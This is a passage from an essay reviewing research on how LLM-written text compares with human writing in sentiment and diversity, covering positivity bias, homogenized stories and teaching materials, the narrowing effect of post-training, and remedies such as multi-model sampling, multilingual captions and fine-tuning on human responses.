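Averaging the values of words from a word list, instead of adding them, avoids the length problem. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, did this for answers to 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Seven models answered in assigned roles, such as a Hindu or a supporter of a particular party, and people who identified with those roles answered the same questions. The list's values run from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), and the researchers left out near-neutral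 words (between 4 and 6). The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60.

The models used words such as "freedom" and "harmony" more often than people did, and "violence" and "corruption" less often. Asked who deserves credit for Bangladesh's independence, a human supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party called the rival party's account "a deliberate distortion of history". GPT-5, in the same role, wrote only that the title "Father of the Nation" "should not be monopolized". Some of the difference in scores may be less meaningful, because the models also used "liberation" more often and the word list counts it as a happy word even when it is part of the name of the Liberation War of 1971, the subject of several questions.

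Prama and colleagues attribute the gap to the "Pollyanna Principle", a preference for positive words. People have this preference too. The human average of 5.60 is above the neutral value of 5, and the paper cites earlier work by Dodds and others that found a universal positivity bias in human language. The human descriptions of pictures also scored above 0 in both image studies. A model that learned from human writing would therefore probably have a positive average even if nothing in its later training made its writing more positive, so only a difference between models and people needs explaining.

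*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared real interviews and tweets in the dialect with ones written by three models. GPT-4o-mini's writing was clearly more positive than people's, while Gemma 2's and Llama 3's was only slightly more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average VADER sentiment score per sentence was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini.

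Scoring single sentences reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. In the interviews, sentences averaged about 60 characters for people, 68 for Gemma, 73 for Llama and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, and the sentiment scores rank in the same order. (The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's total in "word tokens", but the number only makes sense as a count of characters.) With the tweets included, Llama's sentences were the longest, so sentence length can't fully explain why GPT-4o-mini stands out.

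A higher score also doesn't mean a more flattering description. The model interviews often featured poverty, gangs and absent fathers, which the researchers identify as stereotypes, but the models tended to make these stories uplifting. One of Gemma's narrators, for example, recalled a tough childhood with little money, "but we had each other".

### A higher average or a narrower range?

Average tone and range of tone can change separately. Someone who calls every street delightful and someone who calls every street ordinary both have a narrow range, but the first person's average is high and the second's is close to neutral.

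An older captioning system wrote neutral captions more often than people did. Krotov, Tebo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating authenticity and quality of image captions via sentiment and semantic analyses*, scored captions of MS COCO photographs with a sentiment classifier that puts most of them near 0. About 6% of the human captions scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with about 1.5% of the captions by BLIP, a model from 2022. The human scores also extended further on the positive side, so there is no sign that BLIP was more positive than people. BLIP had learned from the plain, factual captions in this dataset. Current assistants also go through preference training, which might favour a warmer tone.

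When models edit essays, they can add both positive and negative language. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, then counted the words that a standard list links to particular emotions. The models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of words linked to trust by 17% to 53%, but they also increased the density of negative words by 24% to 38%. When the students revised their own essays, most of these densities changed by less than 5%.

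Such edits can raise a net sentiment score without changing the balance of tone very much. Suppose a draft has six positive and three negative words per hundred, and a model increases them by 45% and 30%, to 8.7 and 3.9. The difference between the two grows by 60%, from 3 to 4.8, but the positive share of the emotional words rises only from 67% to 69%. Part of the increase in emotional words may come from denser prose in general, because the models also added adjectives and removed many pronouns and words like "the", which carry no emotion.

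In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) found the opposite change, even though their material included the same collection of essays. They asked models to improve argumentative texts and measured polarity on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For Llama 3.1, the average fell from 0.132 to 0.114. Nearly half of the texts lost more than a fifth of their polarity, while a little over a quarter gained more than a fifth. Polarity fell on all the English collections, but a set of short German arguments became much more positive. They found no general positivity bias and concluded that the models were making the texts more neutral.

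The two editing studies used different models, prompts and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that models don't make everything they write more positive. Describing a photograph differs from revising an argument because the model has no existing text whose tone it can follow.

In the Geograph comparison, the models' high averages also limit how much their scores can vary. On a scale from −1 to 1, descriptions that average 0.975 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.22, compared with 0.92 for descriptions that average 0.387, as the human ones do. Descriptions with similar scores can still differ in tone, because SiEBERT estimates how likely a text is to be positive, not how positive it is. For example, "A pleasant enough street" and "the loveliest street in England" could both score close to 1.

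## Does the gap appear when no image is involved?

Several text-only comparisons also find less variety in models' writing than in people's, so the gap can't come only from what models miss in photographs. Geograph contributors often knew things their pictures didn't show, such as the name of a village, but people and models writing a short story can start from the same prompt. Other studies find that models use more varied words than people do, but those studies mostly measure variety within single texts.

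### Maths problems and essay feedback

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two teaching tasks. The first was writing maths practice problems. The human problems were 1,477 questions from Illustrative Mathematics, a published school curriculum. Each model was given a summary of a curriculum unit and wrote problems for it at temperature 1. The second task was commenting on student essays. Experienced teachers, 61 in all, had written 3,021 comments on 448 essays, and the models commented on essays from the same collection.

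The researchers first discarded unclear, wrong or irrelevant texts from both sides, so that nonsense couldn't count as variety. They then compared texts within each curriculum unit or writing assignment, using random samples with as many model texts as human ones. For wording, they used a version of Self-BLEU that averages the overlap between pairs of texts, so a larger set offers no extra chances of a match. For meaning, they averaged the cosine similarity between pairs. On both measures, a higher score means less variety:

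| Task | Measure | People | Six models | Models above people by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Self-BLEU | 0.394 | 0.683–0.931 | 73–136% |
| Maths problems | Embedding similarity | 0.347 | 0.491–0.735 | 41–112% |
| Essay feedback | Self-BLEU | 0.270 | 0.391–0.535 | 45–98% |
| Essay feedback | Embedding similarity | 0.246 | 0.312–0.369 | 27–50% |

The maths comparison favours people in one respect, because curriculum authors plan their problems as a set and avoid repeats, while the models wrote each problem without seeing the others. When the researchers asked for twenty problems at once, the embedding similarity of Gemini's problems fell from 0.536 to 0.342, just below the human figure. Much of Gemini's gap in meaning therefore came from writing problems one at a time. The other five models stayed above the human figure.

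The feedback comparison is more even, because teachers and models both responded to particular essays. But it compares 61 teachers with one model at a time, and the study matched the number of texts but not their length. Some teachers wrote comments as short as "comma after to". BLEU penalizes a text shorter than the one it is compared with, so a set that mixes short and long comments gets a lower Self-BLEU score regardless of wording.

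Another of the study's results depends much less on length and encoders. Tan and colleagues used a model to sort the texts by what a student has to do, and its labels matched their own in 88% to 96% of a sample. About 49% of the human maths problems required a calculation, such as solving 3*x* + 5 = 20, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Less than 1% of the models' problems required students to analyse someone's reasoning, and less than 1% required them to connect two representations. In the essay feedback, 48% of human comments and 73% of model comments were requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling.

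Asking the models for twenty problems at once lowered their share of calculation problems, but only to 64%. A set of problems can therefore vary more in subject and wording while students still do mostly the same thing.

### What happens without names, numbers and quotations

Two maths problems can look different only because one is about Jada and 30 degrees and the other is about Diego and 45. To remove such differences, Tan and colleagues replaced names, numbers and variables with labels. In the essay feedback, they did the same with quotations from the essay and with suggested rewrites or additions. A comment about the misspelling "assitance" became "Check spelling: [quote] should be [rewrite]".

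This masking widened the semantic gap for essay feedback from 27–50% to 48–59%. The similarity of the human comments barely changed, rising from 0.246 to 0.257, while Gemini's rose from 0.312 to 0.380. Much of the apparent variety in the models' comments had come from the students' own words and the replacements offered for them. The labels may exaggerate this effect, because they are shared text and make the models' comments more alike if those comments contain more of them. Deleting the passages instead of labelling them would test this.

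Masking had the opposite effect on maths problems, shrinking the gap in embedding similarity from 41–112% to 17–60% and the gap in Self-BLEU from 73–136% to 25–56%. Some of this is arithmetic, because shared labels raise every similarity score, so the same difference becomes a smaller percentage. The mean pairwise distance between human problems was 1.64 times the average model's before masking and 1.56 times afterwards. Names and numbers therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

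The Geograph comparison has no test like this, although place names could account for some of the variety in its human texts. The outcome can't be predicted from the teaching results, because masking removes a much larger share of a ten-word caption with two place names than of a maths problem.

### Stories from the same prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) controlled length much more closely. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories and others write them. For each prompt, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words that were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then each wrote two stories per prompt, with the same word limits.

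Judges saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. They considered theme, events and outcome, and were told to ignore style, names and setting. Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86% of them. To cover all 53,240 triplets, the researchers had GPT-5 summarize each story's theme, events and outcome, then compared the summaries' embeddings. This method's choices matched the human judges' choices 82% of the time.

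The study's measure of self-similarity is how often the judge prefers a candidate from the same source as the reference to one from another source. A score of 50% would mean no preference. Most of the larger models scored between 80% and 90%, while people scored 30.8%. (Asking for different stories or raising the temperature did little to make the models' stories more varied.)

These scores compare two stories by one model with two stories by different people, so some of the difference could reflect the habits of individual writers. A fairer test uses stories by different models. When the reference came from one model, one candidate from another model, and the other candidate from a person, the human judges chose the second model's story 91.1% of the time.

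The human score of 30.8% is also informative, because it means that a human story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. To see why this suggests compression, imagine the stories for one prompt as points in space. Let *h*² be the average squared distance of human stories from their own centre, *m*² the same for model stories, and *b* the distance between the two centres. Then:

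average squared distance between two human stories = 2*h*²

average squared distance between a human story and a model story = *h*² + *m*² + *b*²

The second distance is smaller only if *m*² + *b*² is less than *h*², so the model stories must be less spread out than the human ones. The argument is approximate, because the judges made choices instead of measuring distances. But the competing stories came from all ten models, so the argument applies to the models as a group, not just to one model that repeats itself.

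Small models gave a different pattern. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged the stories directly, and the researchers kept only its most confident choices. When the alternatives came from the four leading models, GPT-5 matched a human story to the other human story only 6.8% of the time. When they came from three versions of a small model, OLMo 3 7B, it did so 50% of the time. The small model's stories were still similar to one another but further from what people wrote, which corresponds to a larger *b*.

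The gap also narrowed when all three stories came from different prompts. GPT-5 then judged a model's story to be closer to a human one up to 31.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.9% when the prompt was the same. Different prompts make any set of texts more varied, including the essays on many questions that Su and colleagues studied, where they found almost no gap in meaning. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, found a much larger gap, with essays written by AI alone having 63.6% lower semantic dispersion than essays by unaided people.

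Summarizing theme, events and outcome may also capture meaning better than embedding a whole text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning. Whole-text embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at only 0.417. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but raters gave it only 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning. The embedding results for teaching materials are therefore less reliable than the differences in the tasks they contain for students.

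### Studies that find more varied words in model texts

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* compares essays by 240 people with 120 essays by four ChatGPT models, 30 from each, on whether it is better to have broad knowledge or to specialize. The study reports moving-average type-token ratios of 42.99 for the models and 38.49 for people. These figures appear to be the average number of different words in each 50-word window, in which case the ratios would be 0.86 and 0.77.

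The models' essays were much longer (an average of 466 words, against 273), but length can't explain this result because every window contains 50 words. Newer models also scored higher than older ones (44.97 for o4-mini, 41.28 for GPT-3.5). The human scores hardly differed by education or first language. The researchers paid people a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to write quickly and repeat themselves more.

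The study's "dispersion" score measures repetition within 20 words, not semantic dispersion (spread in meaning). People scored higher because they repeated themselves more, so this doesn't show that the human essays had more varied ideas.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found a similar pattern in scientific papers. They compared 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with 100 written by a system based on DeepSeek models, and calculated DISTINCT-n separately for each paper:

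| Sequence length | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.260 | 0.432 |
| Two words | 0.707 | 0.817 |
| Three words | 0.884 | 0.905 |

The paper describes the single-word score as nearly twice as high for models, although the ratio is closer to 1.7. The model papers were also shorter, averaging 4,615 words against 5,548, which raises their scores. But length can't explain most of the difference in single words. Even if the last 933 words of a typical human paper contained no new words, cutting them would raise its score only from 0.260 to about 0.312.

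The content of the papers might explain more of the gap. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so its papers may have repeated the names of methods and datasets less often. The gap almost disappears for three-word sequences, so the models' advantage is mainly in individual words.

### Do these findings conflict?

The essay and paper studies measure variety only within each text, so they don't conflict with the evidence of compression. The essay study does contain a small hint of uniformity between texts. The window scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.1 within each group of 30 human essays, but only 0.6 to 0.8 for each model. Longer essays give steadier averages, but the difference in length is too small to explain all of this. Each model's essays were therefore more alike in how much they repeated words, though not necessarily in content.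 Pooling 30 essays by one model and 30 by people, all cut to the same length, would test directly for compression of wording.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model-written documents in nine datasets. For eight of them, Llama 3 rewrote human documents while keeping their meaning. The ninth contained human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The model documents were individually more varied than the human ones, but across each collection the models used a narrower range of rare words.

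The researchers ranked the words in each collection by frequency and measured how quickly frequency falls with rank. Beyond the 2,000 most common words, frequency fell faster in the model texts than in the human texts in all nine datasets. In ANTIQUE, a collection of informal forum answers, a word ten times further down the ranking was about 44 times rarer in the human answers and 71 times rarer in the rewritten ones. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the original answers averaged 40 words and the rewritten ones 41 to 43.

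One possible explanation is that models avoid repetition by using synonyms. Where a person writes "useful" three times, a model might write "useful", "valuable" and "beneficial", so each text repeats fewer words. But if the model makes the same substitutions in every text, the collection gains only a few common words, while human writers each add their own unusual words.

Corrected spelling may also contribute to the gap, because forum posts contain many typos, which count as rare words until a model removes them. In HotpotQA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with corresponding figures of 26 and 30.

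Studies that pool large amounts of text also find a wider vocabulary in human writing. Massaro's *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared about 8 million words of human text with the same amount from various models. The human text contained 122,758 different words and the model text 46,260. Text length can't explain this difference because the totals were equal, but the study didn't match topics, and names and typing errors could have enlarged the human vocabulary. Those factors don't easily explain why the models repeated ordinary phrases such as "one of the most", which they used 2,787 times, compared with 870 times for people.

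*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares texts of unequal length by tracking how vocabulary grows as text accumulates. The models' responses were about three times as long as the human ones, but human vocabulary grew much faster.

The following table sorts the main results by what they measure:

| Study | What the score measures | More varied | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* | Words within an essay | Models | Equal windows |
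| Li, Gu and colleagues | Words within a paper | Models | Human papers 20% longer |
| Huang and colleagues | Rare words across a collection | People | Similar in half of the rewritten collections |
| Massaro | Words across a collection | People | Equal totals |
| Tan and colleagues | Wording and meaning between texts | People | Not matched |
| D K and Hatzel | Narrative between texts | People | Same word limits |

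One result fits this division less well. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* calculated the entropy of word types across whole collections, and all but one of the models scored higher than people. People scored 4.727, and the exception scored 4.700. Entropy depends heavily on how evenly a writer uses common words, and rare words contribute little. Huang and colleagues found that models used the 2,000 most common words more evenly than people did in eight of their nine datasets. Models can therefore score higher on entropy even when people use many more rare words.

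## What narrows the output, and can variety be restored?

Post-training probably removes much of the variety, and the data used seem to matter at least as much as the training method. This evidence comes from models that answer text prompts, so extending it to image descriptions is an inference. Simple remedies such as raising the temperature have achieved little. Telling models what to write about and fine-tuning them on human responses have both worked better.

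### Where variety disappears during training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* studies Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers published a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. The researchers measured variety of meaning by encoding the 16 answers with mpnet, the same encoder as in the Geograph comparison, and averaging the distances between all pairs.

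Three training routes start from the same base model. On the Think route, the model learns to reason step by step before it answers, from about 2.3 million examples by two other AI models. On the Instruct route, it learns to answer directly, from a wider mix of sources. Both routes continue with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, and then with reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much semantic variety each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

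| Route | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct used the same three methods but lost their variety at different stages. The researchers link this to the data, since answers from only two teacher models are likely to resemble one another. However, Instruct fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, which complicates the comparison. The −38% therefore includes a recovery, because training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. Preference training then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, and the two ended at almost the same level.

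The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training changed them so little, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their stories were no better than the base model's. On the same maths problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also cites several studies in which variety fell significantly during reinforcement learning. Those studies judged variety by whether repeated attempts at a problem included at least one correct answer.

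### More varied words, more similar meanings

Across the 15 tasks, the average distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different answers in a set, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 for sets of 16 answers.

Variety of wording, however, mostly stayed level or rose, as measured by Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, a length-corrected version of DISTINCT-n. The contrast with semantic distance was sharpest for stories, which would have seemed more varied after training if only wording had been measured. Between the base model and the finished Think model, their wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

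Part of the rise in the wording score may have come from less repetition inside each story. The score pools all 16 stories, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase will score low even if its stories have nothing in common. D K and Hatzel left the Olmo 3 base model out of their own study because it didn't write coherent stories and kept breaking the word limit. The incoherence also makes its semantic variety less impressive, since 16 rambling texts can easily be far apart in meaning. A language model that compared the stories chose those of the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

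For tasks with checkable answers, the Olmo researchers separated the removal of mistakes from a narrowing of good answers by recalculating variety using correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of good answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of coding problems and less than 10% for another. Descriptions of a street have no answer key, but some of their variety also comes from mistakes and is not worth restoring.

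The Olmo study also has no human answers, so it shows that post-training made models less varied than their base model, but not whether they are less varied than people. If a base model is more varied than people, some narrowing could bring it closer to them.

### How preference training amplifies small differences

In preference training, developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate a reward for each possible answer. They then adjust the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as (called the base model here for simplicity). A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

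new probability of a text ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same result but skips the separate step of estimating rewards. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that the exponential can turn a small gap in reward into a strong preference. (They define β the other way round, so a larger value in their paper means a weaker penalty.)

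Suppose that the base model has two captions for the wet street. It writes "a quiet street with parked cars" with probability 0.6 and "a wet street with a smashed bus shelter" with probability 0.4. The first caption's reward is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The first caption then gains a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.39, relative to the second:

0.6 × 7.39 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) = 4.43 / 4.83 = 0.92

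The bus shelter has dropped from 40% of captions to 8%, though the gap behind this change is only 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn choices into rewards, a gap of 0.2 means that 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, of raters prefer the first caption. That caption now makes up 92% of the output.

The outcome depends heavily on β. With a β of 1, the first caption's probability would rise only from 0.6 to 0.65. If raters liked both captions equally, the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so preference training narrows the output only when raters lean consistently toward one caption.

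Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have such a leaning. They call it typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text, and connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. In their model, the reward is the true quality of a text plus α times the logarithm of its base probability, where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives:

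new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

For two equally good captions, only the first factor matters. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the caption with a base probability of 0.6 rises to 0.92. This is the same shift as before because the bias creates the same reward gap of about 0.2 (0.5 times the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). The bias always favours what the base model was already most likely to write, so it acts as a tiebreaker when many answers are equally good.

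To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where raters had judged both answers in a pair equally correct. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. (These come from the average probability per token, so they can't go straight into the formula for whole texts.)

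The result could also mean that raters rewarded clear writing instead of familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one is probably also more predictable. The effect on the model's output would be much the same.

The Olmo results limit how much typicality bias can explain, because the Think route lost 62% of its variety before preference training began. The bias may have come indirectly from the teacher models, which had probably been through preference training themselves. But even with perfectly unbiased preference data, a developer would still have had a narrow Think model.

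None of these experiments involved image descriptions, but it is reasonable to expect similar effects there because developers often build vision-language models around existing language models. LLaVA, for example, contains the language model LLaMA. The formula could also help explain the descriptions' positive tone. If 55% of raters prefer the more pleasant of two captions, preference training could make the pleasant one dominate, which would raise the average sentiment and reduce variety. Having a vision-language model describe the Geograph photographs after each stage of its training would test both ideas.

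### Turning up the randomness

D K and Hatzel tried to make stories more varied by changing how models choose words. They tested three Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints, one each after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They combined five temperatures between 0.2 and 1 with four settings of top-p, the cut-off used in nucleus sampling. Top-p made no consistent difference. Temperature mattered only for the checkpoint that hadn't been through preference training. As the temperature rose, the rate at which a judge matched that checkpoint's stories with each other instead of with another source's (its self-similarity) fell from 99.2% to 76.9%.

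One would expect this if preference training makes a model assign nearly all the probability to one word. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.2, the model picks the likelier word 88% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, it picks it 60% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same change in temperature only lowers the likelier word's share from almost 100% to 99%. Much higher temperatures would make the rarer word appear more often, but they would also produce words that make no sense.

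Even at temperature 1, the judge rarely rated the fine-tuned checkpoint's stories as closer to a human story than to another model's story. Random sampling raised one measure of variety for image captions, but most of the increase seemed to come from a single model's odd text.

### Asking for something different

D K and Hatzel also tried asking for variety directly. They had models take turns writing stories for a prompt, gave each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the judge still matched model stories with other model stories far more often than with human ones.

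The test could have missed a modest improvement. Its judge, a small model trained to imitate similarity judgements, agreed with people 77% of the time. The judge's choices might also have barely changed if all the models' stories had become more varied by a similar amount.

Another approach is to request several answers at once. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke, in which the coffee gets mugged. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different jokes. The most likely single joke is the same every time, but the most likely list of five jokes contains some variety. In creative writing, this technique produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

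Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the technique with an ordinary request for as many answers as possible. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the ordinary request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage was 92.4% with the ordinary request and 93.8% with probabilities. The benefit probably comes from asking for the answers together, which also helped when Gemini wrote twenty maths problems at once.

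A model describing streets might take the same five angles on every street. The user also has to choose which description to keep, and a user who always keeps the first may not benefit.

Asking a model to take a particular point of view has so far changed its descriptions little, as with the UK prompt for the Geograph pictures. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest training as one possible reason. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train three models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took the trained side by default. With more training, they increasingly took it even when prompted to take the other side.

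In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on identification questions alone restored much of their ability to switch sides, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. The original training was far more one-sided than any commercial model's, so these results show what such training can do, but they don't establish that GPT-5.2 or Claude had lost the ability to describe a street as a local would.

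### Combining several models

People who comment on the same thing react to different parts of it. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of models could do the same. The researchers collected comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos about news, pop culture and technology. The comments date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them. (The paper reports more than 2 million comments, but its dataset table adds up to about 1.1 million.) The study used 35 models from nine companies, with up to about 15 per video. The models wrote their comments from text about each video, at temperature 1, and the researchers matched the lengths of these comments to those of the human ones.

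The researchers also sorted the human comments on each video into eight or nine "aspects". For a phone review, one aspect might be technical comparisons and another a running joke among fans. In some conditions, they told the models which aspect to write about. From most to least varied in meaning, the results were:

1. People
2. Several models with aspects, and one model with aspects (about equal)
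3. Several models without aspects
4. One model with varied sampling settings
5. One model with ordinary settings

Overall, descriptions from several models with aspects came closest to human ones. Most of the gain in variety of meaning came from the aspects, and adding more models increased it very little. Varying one model's sampling settings gave no significant improvement over leaving them unchanged. In features such as sentiment, humour and sarcasm, human descriptions varied most, followed by those from several models without aspects. However, adding aspects brought the proportions of each feature closer to the human ones.

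The aspects came from human comments, so people had already supplied part of the variety. To see whether this mattered, Tripto and colleagues had a model propose the aspects from the content of newer videos. The gap between people and models stayed about the same size. This suggests that a model can plan a varied set of comments in advance, even though it doesn't produce one by answering the same request repeatedly.

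Adding models has a built-in limit. Suppose that two comments by the same model have an average similarity of *w*, and two comments by different models have a lower average similarity of *b*. If *K* models contribute equally, two comments drawn at random come from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so:

average similarity = *b* + (*w* − *b*)/*K*

With a *w* of 0.8 and a *b* of 0.7, the average similarity is 0.80 with one model, 0.75 with two, 0.72 with five and 0.71 with fifteen. Adding models can't bring the average below 0.70, the similarity between different models. Tripto and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with a large gain from the first few models and little from later ones. Models from one company were also more similar to each other than to models from other companies, so a fifth model from the same company adds less than the formula implies.

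As the number of comments per video grew, variety fell faster for models than for people. A reader who sees only ten comments may not notice this difference. When annotators rated sets of ten comments for 30 videos, several models with aspects nearly matched people on diversity, but the human comments scored higher on naturalness and authenticity.

### Captions in several languages

Changing the language of captions can also change what they mention. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) used about 3,600 pictures that native or fluent speakers had captioned under the same instructions. They translated captions from six languages into English, added captions written in English, and used software to extract the objects, relations and attributes in each. For example, "a cup on a table" contains two objects and one relation.

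Three captions in the same language mentioned an average of 2.98 different objects and 1.77 relations between them. Three captions in three different languages mentioned 4.35 objects and 2.94 relations, increases of 46% and 66%. The researchers repeated the test with captions from LLaVA and Google's Vertex captioning service. Multilingual sets again mentioned more, but the increases were smaller, averaging 22% for objects and 19% for relations.

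Most of the added objects don't seem to be made up. When the researchers counted only objects from an existing list for each picture, Vertex's captions in English, French and Chinese still covered 24% more objects than three English captions did.

Ye and colleagues also recorded the largest cosine distance between any two of the three captions of a picture:

| Captions by | Three in English | One each in English, French and Chinese |
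|---|---|---|
| People | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Vertex | 0.19 | 0.37 |

In the English column, three human captions of one picture differed more from one another than three captions by either model. The studies of people describing the same picture lack this comparison. The annotators had all seen the same example caption, meant to make their style consistent, which should have narrowed the gap between people and models. However, both models are old, and a higher temperature might have made their captions more varied.

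In the other column, one model writing in three languages can match the spread of people writing in one language, but both models still fell short of people writing in three. Translation doesn't seem to cause the effect, because a multilingual encoder gave the same overall result on the untranslated captions.

Switching languages worked about as well as switching models. One model writing in three languages mentioned 92% as many objects as three models writing in English. Someone with only one model can therefore get a wider range of captions by using it in several languages, provided that it writes them well. LLaVA's Japanese and Korean, for example, were too poor to include.

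### Pointing models at different things

Waheed and An (2025), in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, made captions more varied by changing what the model looks at. They used one program to divide a picture into regions and had BLIP, an older captioning model, describe the regions separately. They measured variety with Div-2, which is closely related to DISTINCT-2 and compares the captions of one picture with each other. On MS COCO, BLIP scored 0.179 when it always chose the most likely words, because it repeated the same caption. It scored 0.387 with nucleus sampling and 0.735 when it described regions separately, compared with 0.748 for human captions.

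The nearly human score doesn't mean that the captions were like human ones. A random baseline whose captions barely matched the pictures scored 0.868, so anything that makes captions differ more from each other will raise the score. The region-based captions still fit the pictures almost as well as BLIP's ordinary captions did. But the method divides a picture mechanically, while a person chooses what is worth mentioning, such as a smashed bus shelter rather than the kerb.

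Examples from people can supply some of that judgement. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) had the model Llama 3.2 rewrite English captions as Japanese or German speakers might write them. For each picture, they found the most similar picture with a native speaker's caption and showed the model how that caption differed from the English one. In one case, a Japanese speaker had mentioned a snowboarder's blue clothing, and the model added a red hat to its caption of a skier.

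Adding these rewrites and two simpler kinds to an image search system's training data improved its average recall on native speakers' captions by up to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers measured search results, not variety, so this is only indirect evidence. But unlike the UK prompt, Buettner and colleagues' method gave the model a different example for each picture, and so new information about what a person might notice in it.

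### Fine-tuning on human responses

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models directly with the people they were supposed to imitate. Their measure starts from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. To calculate it, one squares the probability of each answer and adds up the squares. The collision ratio *R* then compares the model with people:

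*R* = collision probability of the model / collision probability of people

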